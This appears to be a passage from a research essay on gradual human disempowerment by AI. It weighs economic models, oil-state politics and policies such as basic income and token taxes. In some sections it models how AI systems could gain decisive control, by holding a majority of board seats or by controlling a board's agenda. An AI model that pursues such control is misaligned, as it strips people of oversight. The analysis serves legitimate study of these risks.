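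Kulveit also calculates that if a forecast ignores ten questions that could each reverse its result, and the usual assumption about each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the forecast holds in only 0.6 percent of cases. This treats the ten questions as independent, but several aren't. A government strong enough to enforce property rights can probably also collect taxes and stop AI systems from owning land. If the ten assumptions were either all right or all wrong, the forecast would hold in 60 percent of cases. But Kulveit notes that some forecasts depend on assumptions that contradict one another, and such a forecast could never hold. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

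Some economists agreed. One commented that publishing research on transformative AI is "a nightmare" because referees dislike unfamiliar assumptions, while small changes to old models are easy to publish. This economist has proposed dividing production into hardware and software instead of capital and labor, because AI has features of both. An economics professor who also uses this division wrote in the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people control.

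Another reader of Kulveit's essay asked for examples of models that give wrong answers, noting that a model that predicts very fast growth or a falling labor share can still be right if some consumers are AI systems. Kulveit named two works from his footnotes, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). He put the chance that their central assumptions hold at roughly one in a thousand for the first and one in a hundred for the second.

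Acemoglu forecasts only ten years ahead and doesn't expect anything like AGI in that time, so he may be wrong about AI, but he isn't hiding an assumption about property. Trammell and Patel do consider full automation. They argue that a shortage of workers has so far limited the return on capital, since hammers are worth less when there aren't enough people to use them. Once machines replace workers, they argue, the rich can go on accumulating, and the descendants of the most patient investors end up owning nearly everything. This assumes that courts will still enforce the investors' claims generations from now, which is the sort of assumption Kulveit means.

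After reading a longer critique of that essay, the reader agreed that Trammell should say he assumes well-aligned AI and working courts and markets, but didn't think he needed to list ten assumptions. That seems about right for an essay on inequality, because its warning doesn't depend on property lasting forever. But the essay would be a poor reason to expect index funds to protect people, because that depends on property staying secure, which is the main thing in doubt.

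Kulveit exempts Korinek from the criticism, though the chart Kulveit and his coauthors adapted comes from a model in which one household owns everything. By his count, perhaps five to ten economists are working seriously on such questions. Others say the number is growing, and Stanford has offered a summer course on the economics of transformative AI.

### Models and measurements from 2026

If people can lose influence without losing income, researchers need a way to measure influence directly. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the American research institute RAND, proposes one based on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing among themselves, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make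 it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

In a board of five people who decide by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If the company gives two of the seats to AI systems, only one of the ten is entirely human, so the three people can win without an AI's vote only if they all agree. If a third seat goes to an AI, the two remaining people can't decide anything without AI support, while the three AI systems can form a majority without them. People lose control at the third replacement, even though it looks no bigger than the first two. Counting the entirely human coalitions could give a warning before then.

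Moon and Boudreaux call this kind of replacement "human disenfranchisement" when people lose their roles and "AI enfranchisement" when AI systems gain them. They add a third route, in which AI controls the agenda. If an AI chooses which three of a hundred proposals reach an all-human board, the board loses much of its power even though its members still cast every vote. This kind of influence is probably already the most common, and it is harder to measure than who holds the seats.

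Their model ends in a state where a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of AI systems, but it could also be a president and two chief executives, so in this model the outcome Kulveit fears and the one Davidson expects are versions of the same thing. The model also doesn't account for whether anyone needs the people who are left out, so a workforce that never had a seat on the board could lose all its leverage without changing anything in the model.

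*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models whether people could take tasks back after giving them to AI. It cites a study of doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopies. When they worked without it again, their detection rate was 21 percent lower. In the model, people's abilities hold up until AI passes about 0.85 on a scale of capability, then collapse and recover extremely slowly. Doing 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability.

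The threshold comes from the model's equations, not from observing a society, so the exact number doesn't mean much. The colonoscopy result is evidence that skills can fade within months, which supports the claim that people might find it hard to reverse course. But people can keep their skills and still lose leverage. A hospital that made its doctors practice one day a week would have a good backup, but it could still need them for only that one day.

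*Who's in Charge?* (2026), the largest measurement so far, analyzes 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that users were coming to believe false things, adopting values that weren't their own or acting against their values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in those about relationships and other personal matters. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so even that rate could affect many of them.

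This is a different kind of disempowerment from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a user can come to rely on a chatbot's judgment over her own and keep her job, or the reverse. The paper connects the two through work. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. Those teams may win because they are faster, even if the AI has changed their human members' goals. Testing that would require data on who wins contracts and promotions and what they then do with them, and conversation logs don't contain that data.

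## Whether losing economic value means losing political power

Losing economic leverage would matter much less if governments kept looking after people they didn't need. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes the fullest case that they wouldn't. It starts from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and treat their people worse than countries with varied economies. Many of these countries are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from sources such as oil and little from taxing their citizens' work.

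A government funded by taxes on work has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax, while one funded by oil needs only enough roads and engineers to get the oil to a port. Drago and Laine expect AGI to put every government in the same position as the oil-funded one. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because AI doesn't run out and could also replace soldiers and officials. Parents might still want human teachers, but a government that gained nothing from educated children would have no reason to pay for schools.

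Drago and Laine say that culture and institutions can hold out against such incentives, though they expect incentives to matter most in the long run. Their argument needs four premises:

1. States gave people rights and services because they needed them.
2. States that need people less give them less.
3. Income from AI would affect states in the way that income from oil has.
4. Nothing else, such as votes, courts, ownership or rivalry among elites, would make up for the loss.

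A government may need its people in several ways. It may want their money, fear their anger or depend on their daily work, and AI could end one of these without ending the others.

### Taxes, revolts and strikes

*War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares European rulers to racketeers. They took money and men to win wars, and people's resistance forced them to offer protection and accept limits on their power. In 1640, for example, Charles I recalled the English Parliament after 11 years because he couldn't afford a war against the Scots. By the next summer, Parliament had made him agree not to dissolve it without its consent. Soldiers could also expect something in return. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to younger men who had served.

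Tilly borrows an example from the historian Frederic Lane, in which a prince collects 75 million pounds in taxes, spends 50 million on armed force and keeps the rest. His subjects can put pressure on him by refusing to pay or to fight. If AI companies paid the 75 million and machines did the fighting, he would lose nothing if they refused. Tilly adds that no monarch could govern more than a small city-state by armed force alone, so kings also needed local lords, and later officials, to carry out their orders. AI might remove that need, which oil wealth has never done.

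Tilly admits that the essay offers "no evidence worthy of the name", and there are obvious exceptions, such as the Russian tsars, who conscripted peasants for up to 25 years without giving them a vote.

The threat of revolt works differently. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that a rich elite gave the vote to people who would then tax it because the elite feared revolution and couldn't otherwise make a believable promise to share its wealth. Suppose each poor person could gain 6 pounds a year from a revolution, after allowing for what the fighting would destroy. The rich offer each of them 10 pounds a year not to revolt, but everyone knows the rich will pay only in years when a revolution is possible. If that is one year in ten, the offer is worth about 1 pound a year, and the poor do better to revolt. The vote would let the poor tax the rich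 for 10 pounds each every year, which is more than they would gain by revolting, so the rich give them the vote.

If revolution is possible in eight years out of ten, the offer is worth about 8 pounds a year, and the poor accept it without getting the vote. The poor therefore get welfare rather than democracy unless the threat of revolution is rare. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the 19th century, built a welfare state. They attribute Britain's extensions of the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 mainly to fear of revolution.

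They posted a correction to the paper in 2018, *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, but other evidence doesn't depend on the details of their model. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in neighboring countries to measure the threat that European governments faced between 1820 and 1938, and found strong support for the theory. For instance, Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* describes how reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands followed the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany. Neighboring revolutions could also have spread democratic ideas, so fear may not explain the whole effect.

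People don't need jobs to revolt, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's model greater inequality makes revolution more attractive. But when a revolt by the poor has no chance of success, the rich in the model give them neither money nor the vote. Drago and Laine fear that AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless in this way. They compare this to the Bronze Age, when metal for weapons was so scarce that a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield, until iron made it possible to arm many more people. Whether AI ends the threat of revolt depends far more on whether it replaces soldiers and police than on whether it replaces civilian workers such as accountants.

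Strikes are the form of political pressure that depends most directly on work. In April 1893, Belgium's parliament rejected universal male suffrage, and the workers' party called a general strike. Within about a week, parliament gave every adult man a vote, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. A second general strike in 1902, for equal votes, failed. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell has argued that coal gave workers unusual power because a country's energy passed through a few mines and railways that they could shut down, whereas oil needs fewer workers.

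Even so, a few workers can have political leverage if no one can replace them. Striking Iranian oil workers had cut off almost all of the country's oil exports by the end of 1978, and the Shah fled within weeks. People who keep power stations and data centers running could have similar leverage long after most office workers have lost theirs.

| What gives people power | Historical case | What AI would have to replace to end it |
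|---|---|---|
| Rulers need taxes and soldiers | England in 1640, Britain in 1918 | Most taxable work, and armies |
| Rulers fear revolt | Britain in 1832 | Soldiers and police |
| The economy needs workers | Belgium in 1893 | Work in essential industries |

### Needed people without rights

In 1860, American slaveholders held nearly four million people, and the cotton those people grew made up more than half of the country's exports. The South's economy depended on them, yet they had no political rights. Women in most countries did essential work, paid and unpaid, for centuries before they could vote. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that other explanations, such as changing values, probably do more to explain why women got the vote than why poor men did.

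These cases show that states can need people without giving them rights. They are still consistent with the claim that leverage wins rights, because people have leverage only if they can withhold something. An enslaved worker who stopped picking cotton could expect a whipping. When the Civil War made it easier to refuse, hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to the Union side, and about 180,000 Black soldiers, many of them formerly enslaved, served in its army.

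Workers have sometimes lost freedom when their labor became more valuable. The plague of the 14th century killed a large part of Europe's population and made workers scarce. Over the following centuries, English peasants gained higher wages and freedom from serfdom, while landlords in much of eastern Europe bound peasants more tightly to the land. The scarcity helped English peasants bargain for better terms, but it also gave eastern landlords a stronger reason to use force.

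So the first premise holds only for people who could bear the consequences of refusing. This also makes the effects of AI harder to predict than Drago and Laine suggest. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because so many workers were leaving. A government with no use for its people would have less reason to stop them from leaving, but it would also lose one reason to keep them healthy.

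### What oil did to democracy

Most of the evidence that states give less when they need people less comes from oil. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those exporting more oil were more authoritarian, after allowing for several other differences. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities, such as crops, did not. That fits the theory, since coffee and cotton usually need many more workers. Ross reviewed later research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and considered it well established that petroleum makes authoritarian governments more durable.

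But oil states might be authoritarian for reasons unrelated to oil, such as their colonial history. To address this, Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) compared each country with itself over time, using records from as early as 1800. It found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. No country produced 100 dollars' worth of oil per person before 1918, so more than a century of the data could not be used to measure oil's effects. Until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalized the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. The table gives a country's chance of becoming democratic in a given year, where "with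 oil" means production worth more than 100 dollars per person.

| Period | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At the later rates, about 53 percent of undemocratic countries without oil would become democratic within 20 years, compared with about 27 percent of those with oil. Undemocratic countries that produced more than 500 dollars' worth of oil per person had a 0.74 percent chance of becoming democratic each year.

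Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of the 53 resource-reliant countries they studied eventually became more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that this needs a comparison group, just as a drug trial does, because most patients with a cold recover whether or not they take a pill. Countries without much oil moved considerably further toward democracy over the same years.

The timing doesn't quite fit Andersen and Ross's argument. Nationalizations peaked between 1973 and 1976, but in their main model they find a clear negative effect only if they assume the change came between 1982 and 1990. They find no clear effect if they assume it came in 1976 or 1978. Rulers may have needed some years to turn oil money into political control.

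A later study, *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), tested the theory in reverse by following 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world was becoming more democratic in those decades, so the change relative to the trend among oil producers is a better measure. On a 100-point scale, that change was a rise of about 9 points after 15 years, and about 13 points among countries that peaked after 1980. The countries' scores had followed the general trend before the peak, which makes it less likely that something else was already changing them.

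As oil production fell, government revenue fell too, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive. This could have happened because rulers came to depend on their citizens again, or because they ran out of money for bribes and soldiers. A dictator with a windfall can buy loyalty even in a country where everyone's work is essential, so the oil studies test the effect of windfall revenue at least as much as the effect of not needing people's work.

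Researchers still disagree about how much oil hinders democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. Cassidy (2019), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of rocks where oil can form, which governments can't choose, and found that oil production impedes democracy but raises income per person. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that a political curse exists, but they see substantial evidence that oil stabilizes authoritarian rule.

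The second premise is therefore fairly well supported for dictatorships and much less so for democracies. Oil helps dictators stay in power, but Smith and Waldner point out in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that it arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite being major oil producers.

### Norway, Botswana and the Gulf states

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. But Drago and Laine put oil at only about 30 percent of Norwegian state revenue, and the country still needs nurses, teachers and builders. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a windfall well, but not what a democracy would do if it no longer needed most of its workers.

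Botswana was poor when it became independent in 1966, and prospectors found its first major diamond deposit a year later. Diamonds came to make up most of its exports, yet it has held regular elections ever since. One party won all of them until 2024, when it lost during a slump in diamond sales and gave up power peacefully. Botswana shows that a country doesn't have to be rich before a windfall to remain democratic. The timing of the defeat also fits the finding that elections become more competitive when resource money runs short.

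The Gulf states are a harder test. The World Bank classes Saudi Arabia and Oman as high-income countries, and Drago and Laine quote research in which deaths among young children in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, which could hardly have happened if most families were destitute. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, by contrast, an estimated 73.5 percent of people lived on less than 2.15 dollars a day in 2024. *Position*, the 2026 paper that proposes a tax on AI tokens, is therefore wrong to group Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries that earn most of their income from oil but where most citizens live in abject poverty, a claim for which it gives no figures.

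The claim is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where surveys found most households in extreme poverty around 2020. But that poverty followed a collapse in oil income, so Venezuela is a poor example of a government that has enough money not to need its people.

Saudi citizens lack political power. In the 36-country study by Andersen and colleagues, Saudi Arabia in the mid-1970s had the lowest democracy score of any country in any year, 0.013 out of 1. A Saudi family can have free health care and a government salary but cannot vote out the government that provides them.

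The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote at length, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were very poor around 1970, and each later earned a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources. Oman built hospitals and schools. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and in 2010 young children were still dying at a rate of 109 per thousand births. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared revolt. Oman's sultan had come to power in the middle of a rebellion, so he needed to keep his subjects from joining it even though he didn't need their taxes.

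Saudi Arabia did something similar in 2011, announcing around $130 billion in new spending as protests spread through the Arab world. Drago and Laine object that rulers who buy off their people can always return to repression. That is true, but Oman's services have outlasted the rebellion by half a century.

In the Gulf, too, the link between work and benefits is weak. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do almost all the work in private firms. They can't vote, and the state can send them home when their jobs end. Citizens, who do little of this work, get far more from the state. As with data workers, employers need the foreigners as a group but can easily replace any one of them.

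### How AI income would differ from oil income

Oil strengthened rulers most clearly after governments took the profits from foreign companies. Most income from AI now goes to private companies, their suppliers and their investors. A country would become a rentier state only if its government owned those companies or got most of its revenue by taxing them. In 2022, taxes on corporate profits made up about 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether this share rises toward oil's share in petrostates.

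The size of the profits matters too. Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, used data on more than 3,800 oil fields between 1980 and 2012 and found signs of the curse where oil was cheap to produce and very profitable, but not where production was difficult. AI could resemble either kind of field. If several companies sell equally good systems, competition will pass much of the gain to their customers, leaving less profit to fund a government. If one company or state controls the best systems, or the chips that all such systems need, its profits could be enormous.

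Most countries have no leading AI company. If foreign AI systems did most of the work in Kenya, its government would lose the taxes on wages and might get little from the AI companies. Governments of oil producers past their peak could still tax their citizens' incomes, which gave them a reason to bargain with those citizens. Kenya's government would have no oil money and no such incomes to tax, so it would lack that reason to bargain.

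Drago and Laine also worry that a country that supported its people generously would fall behind its rivals. Whether it would depends on how fast its economy grows. If a country spends 25 percent of its national income on pensions, health and schools, and its income grows tenfold, the same services will take only 2.5 percent, provided their total cost stays the same. A rival that spent nothing on these services could still invest a little more, but the difference would matter little unless the two were in a very close race.

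The third premise is the loosest of the four. AI might earn governments less than oil has, or its profits might be spread among more owners. But if it replaced soldiers and officials, rulers could depend less on their people than the rulers of any oil state have.

### What else could protect people

Retirees are a well-known example of people who have political power without doing paid work. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2020, compared with about half of those under 25. In 2005, President George W. Bush tried to move part of Social Security, the public pension system, into private accounts. His party controlled both houses of Congress, but the plan never came to a vote. Pensioners, who could vote, opposed it, and so did many workers.

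Because retirees have that support, their continued influence is much weaker evidence about a society in which everyone has stopped working than about one in which others still work. Most retirees paid into the system for decades, and most workers expect to retire one day or have parents who would otherwise need their help. In a country where almost nobody had ever worked, pensioners and voters would still be numerous, but the government's money would come from AI owners who didn't expect to need such a pension themselves.

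Disabled Americans are a useful comparison because many had never been able to get jobs. In 1977 more than a hundred occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination that it had delayed for years. They won through publicity, moral argument and the embarrassment arresting them would have caused. Such methods need a government that cares what the public thinks, so they work better in a democracy.

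People who lose work to machines may not use their votes to protect their incomes. Jacobs reviews research that links exposure to automation with support for right-wing populist parties, which often don't favor wider welfare payments. Welfare payments have not stopped this shift. Voters may care more about status or immigration than about larger benefits, so a party can win their votes without offering to raise benefits.

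Rivalry among elites can help people who have little bargaining power. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss a theory that parties extended the vote to gain supporters against other parties, as Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives arguably did in Britain in 1867. Two billionaires who fund opposing parties still have to compete for the votes of people they would never hire. This protection depends on both of them respecting elections, and would disappear if they could decide between themselves who governs.

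Votes, courts and something close to ownership have given residents only partial protection in Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue and pays each resident a yearly dividend. In 1999, about 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings for government spending. In 2016, when the state was short of money, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, by about 1,000 dollars per resident. The state's supreme court later ruled that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. The payments continued, but their size became a yearly political fight.

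The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Votes, public sympathy and divided elites have protected people who had little economic leverage. But most of these protections depend on a working democracy, so the premise is more plausible for a country that doesn't have one when AI arrives.

### Whether rights that come first last longer

Drago and Laine think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. They cite Masi and Ricciuti's finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014 and found signs of a political curse when they didn't account for earlier democratic institutions. Both studies suggest that the outcome depends partly on how democratic a country was before the money came. But countries that build democracies early may differ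 in other ways that also protect them.

Brazil provides a better test. Its government shares royalties from offshore oil among municipalities by a formula based on geography, population and oil prices, which no mayor can influence. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu, 2026) compared about 950 municipalities. Where local institutions were weak, mayors used the money to hire more public employees and spend more on their campaigns, and they won reelection more often. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu expected no such effect where courts, councils and auditors could hold mayors to account. The study supports the idea that strong institutions limit the damage, but it can't show whether a windfall would end democracy itself, because all of these municipalities belong to one democracy.

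Guyana, a more recent national case, had held elections for decades when it began producing oil in 2019. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that oil has not fundamentally changed its politics. A few years of oil production is not enough to settle the question, since Venezuela held competitive elections for about four decades before its leaders dismantled most of the checks on their power.

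Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives a reason to expect that rights won early would last. The vote is worth more than a payment because it continues after the threat that produced it has passed. But their model assumes that voters can never lose the vote once they have it. In the American South, Black men gained the vote after the Civil War, and Southern states later took it away with violence, poll taxes and literacy tests. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. Southern landowners depended on Black workers throughout those years.

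Defending a right is still easier than winning one. People who have the vote can use it against a politician who wants to take it away, and judges and officials are used to respecting it. People who lose their economic leverage before they have the vote must persuade rulers to give up power for little in return. So whether people get the vote before they lose their leverage probably matters a good deal, as long as those who run the institutions are willing to uphold them.

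In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many of them moved slowly or avoided using force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down within hours. South Koreans had won their democracy decades earlier, but that night it also depended on soldiers who were reluctant to follow orders. If the president had sent armed drones instead of soldiers, the lawmakers might not have reached the chamber.

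## Whether the three accounts predict the same results from the same policies

Researchers who agree that AI threatens workers may disagree about which government policies would protect people while they still have some leverage. The table compares the most common version of each group's account, though economists in particular disagree among themselves.

| | Economists | AI ethicists | Researchers on gradual disempowerment | How the accounts compare |
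|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cause | Machines can do some tasks for less than people | Some people have poor alternatives and little legal protection | AI can do most work for less than people | **Conflict:** ethicists put unequal power first, the others technology |
| Mechanism | People who lose tasks compete for the remaining ones, unless new tasks or higher output make up for it | Companies can replace any one worker, and contractors shield them from claims | Firms and states that don't need people have less reason to serve them | **Shared:** people who are easy to replace get worse terms. **Missing:** most economic models leave out politics, and only the ethicists include contractors |
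| Who loses to whom | Workers to owners of capital | Workers in poor countries to companies in rich ones | Most people to a few owners, or everyone to AI systems | **Conflict:** owners may or may not win in the end |
| Time scale | Years to decades | Already happening | Probably decades | Compatible |
| AI ability needed | Enough to do some tasks cheaply | Very little | Enough to do nearly all valuable work | Compatible |

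The accounts don't conflict in the last two rows, because they describe different people at different times. Ethicists may be right about a labeler in Nairobi today, economists about an insurance clerk in 2032, and Kulveit and colleagues about nearly everyone in 2060.

The outcomes that matter most for comparing the accounts are the income of displaced workers, the terms data workers get, and people's leverage over firms and governments. A group that doesn't study an outcome may make no prediction about it, which is different from predicting no change.

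### A basic income

If the United States paid every adult 1,000 dollars a month, economists would expect the payments to replace part of displaced workers' lost income and slightly reduce the number of people who work.

In the bargaining formula, unemployment benefits raise a worker's wage because she loses them when she takes the job. She keeps a basic income either way, so it leaves the wage unchanged. It could still help her by letting her hold out longer for a good offer, which would raise her bargaining share. But if she could earn 40 dollars a day elsewhere and an AI could do her job for 60, raising her share from 0.5 to 0.6 would add only 2 dollars a day to her pay.

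Ethicists and economists would both expect the payment to do nothing for a labeler in Nairobi, who wouldn't receive it and whose contract would stay the same. If she did receive it, both would expect her to turn down the worst jobs. The two groups predict nearly the same effects from this policy, though they disagree about whom a good policy should cover.

In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the effect of a basic income depends on whether AI has made human workers unnecessary. While employers still need people, the payment makes it easier to strike or quit. Once they don't, people have no work to withhold and also depend on the state for their income. In models that assume a permanently generous government, this outcome would be a success because everyone's income is restored. The disempowerment argument would look wrong if such payments kept pace with national income for decades without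 much of a political fight, and the models would look wrong if legislators repeatedly cut them.

Trials of basic income have tested only its effects on work. Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. The first group worked one to two hours less a week than the second but didn't end up in better jobs. This is some evidence against the idea that a basic income improves people's bargaining position, though the recipients knew the money would stop, and their employers had plenty of applicants who weren't in the trial.

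The charity GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 Kenyan villages about 23 dollars a month for 12 years. After two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that people worked as much in total as before but had shifted from wage work to their own small businesses. The payment couldn't replace the moderators' salaries in Nairobi, which are roughly 10 to 20 times as large. But the finding suggests that even a small, secure income can give people an alternative to an employer.

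Alaska's dividend has lasted much longer than any trial. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it had no effect on overall employment and raised part-time work by about 1.8 percentage points. It is also the closest thing to a test of dependence on the state, since the governor cut it in 2016 even though most voters had opposed a similar use of the money. The cut fits the disempowerment argument less well than it seems to, because Alaska's economy needed its workers as much as ever in 2016 and that didn't protect their dividend.

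### Wide ownership of AI

People who own part of an AI company would recover some of the income they lose in wages. In *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) argue that a tax is the best way to make the public "a co-owner of AI".

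Economists would mostly judge such a scheme by its dividends. An ethicist would first object that Kenyan labelers would get no shares. The new owners would also profit slightly from cheap labeling. If the companies' labeling costs rose by 100 million dollars a year and the public owned half of the companies, each American adult would lose about 19 cents a year. That is too little to turn voters against better pay for labelers, but the funds and managers acting for the public might still resist it.

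People's leverage depends on who votes the shares and whether people keep them. In November 2025, Norway's oil fund, which owned a little over 1 percent of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Elon Musk worth up to a trillion dollars, but more than three-quarters of the votes were in favor. A public fund with half of the shares could have stopped it. But the people who ran that fund would have enormous power, and if a president appointed them, the scheme could concentrate power instead of spreading it.

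Giving the shares directly to individuals avoids this problem, but people may then sell them. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher that could be exchanged for shares in state companies, and many people who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply to managers and investors. An economist might not object to a voluntary sale, but Kulveit and colleagues would expect people who sell their shares after losing their jobs to have no leverage left. A ban on selling would help, as would Davidson's suggested rule that people may spend only the returns, but either would work only as long as governments kept it in force.

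### A tax on AI use

The United States would need new revenue if AI replaced many workers. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labor. GDP could therefore grow while the money for public services shrank. Five technology companies that sell or distribute AI received 75 billion dollars in federal tax breaks in 2025.

Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, who work at Oxford, have proposed one of the more detailed replacements. Under the token tax in their 2026 paper *Position*, an AI company would pay a percentage of what it bills customers for tokens. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so the company couldn't escape the tax by moving its data centers to a tax haven. Small AI companies would be exempt.

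Cloud providers, whose computers run most AI models, would check the companies' figures and report the tax due to the government. They already keep records of how much computing each customer uses. The checks would have three stages:

1. The cloud provider compares the number of tokens an AI company reports with its own records.
2. If it can't verify the number, it charges for the average amount that such a model uses. Norway has taxed oil companies on a similar principle. A company that reported 200 tokens per answer for a model that typically uses 500 would pay for 500.
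3. If that fails too, the company has to show outside auditors how its model produced the answers.

These checks are needed because AI companies could cheat by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, secretly using a cheaper model, or leaving out the hidden tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues concede that researchers haven't worked out how to do the first two checks reliably, so for now governments would have to rely on the most intrusive one. Other firms could avoid the cloud by running a freely available model on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest catching them with an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

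The design has a more serious problem than cheating. Irwin and colleagues prefer their token tax to a tax on computation because a company that learns to write the same website code with half the computation would pay half as much computation tax but the same token tax. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but their tax is a percentage of the price, so it would also halve if the company passed its savings on to customers.

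They would also tax only final consumption and explicitly exempt a chatbot sold by one business to another. This follows the standard principle in tax theory that taxes should not distort how firms produce things. But an insurer that replaced its claims clerks with AI would pay no token tax, so the tax would do little to discourage the kind of displacement the paper warns about. It would mostly fall on people who buy AI services for themselves.

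Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a different kind of token tax in August 2026. Large AI companies would fund a new agency that creates jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office. They would pay 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. These rates apply while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise with unemployment above that level. Casar explained in an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog that the revenue option stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. Companies would usually owe the revenue-based amount anyway, because the 2 percent tax is higher only if a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue.

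Casar wrote in *The American Prospect* that the tax should slow job loss as well as pay for jobs. At the starting rates, it would hardly slow job loss. In the example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, stopping firms from automating too much takes a tax of 31.50 dollars per job, but 3 percent of the AI's 30-dollar price is only 90 cents. The revenue would be modest too. Each 100 billion dollars of AI sales would yield 3 billion, enough for about 50,000 jobs at a total cost of 60,000 dollars each.

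The rates may not rise much when people need the money, either. In Karger's survey, economists expected rapid AI progress to lower labor force participation much more than it raised unemployment. A rate tied to participation would respond better to that kind of loss.

The bill would tax firms that run free models on their own machines if they used the models to reduce workforce costs. That would be fairly easy to show after a mass layoff, but much harder if a firm stopped hiring juniors, as the payroll data suggest firms have been doing.

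Irwin and colleagues combine the economists' concerns with those of Kulveit and colleagues, whom they cite. But a successful token tax would itself make the state depend on AI for revenue, which Irwin and colleagues warn against. Passing the tax early, as they recommend, could secure the revenue but could not control how later governments spend it.

Irwin has since presented the tax in an October 2026 talk that INET Oxford announced as *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*. The tax would move some money from AI companies to governments, but a government that depends on those companies' sales has a reason to protect them, as oil states protect their oil industries. An economist who looked only at revenue would call the tax a success regardless, but under the disempowerment argument it would succeed only if citizens could control how the state spends the money.

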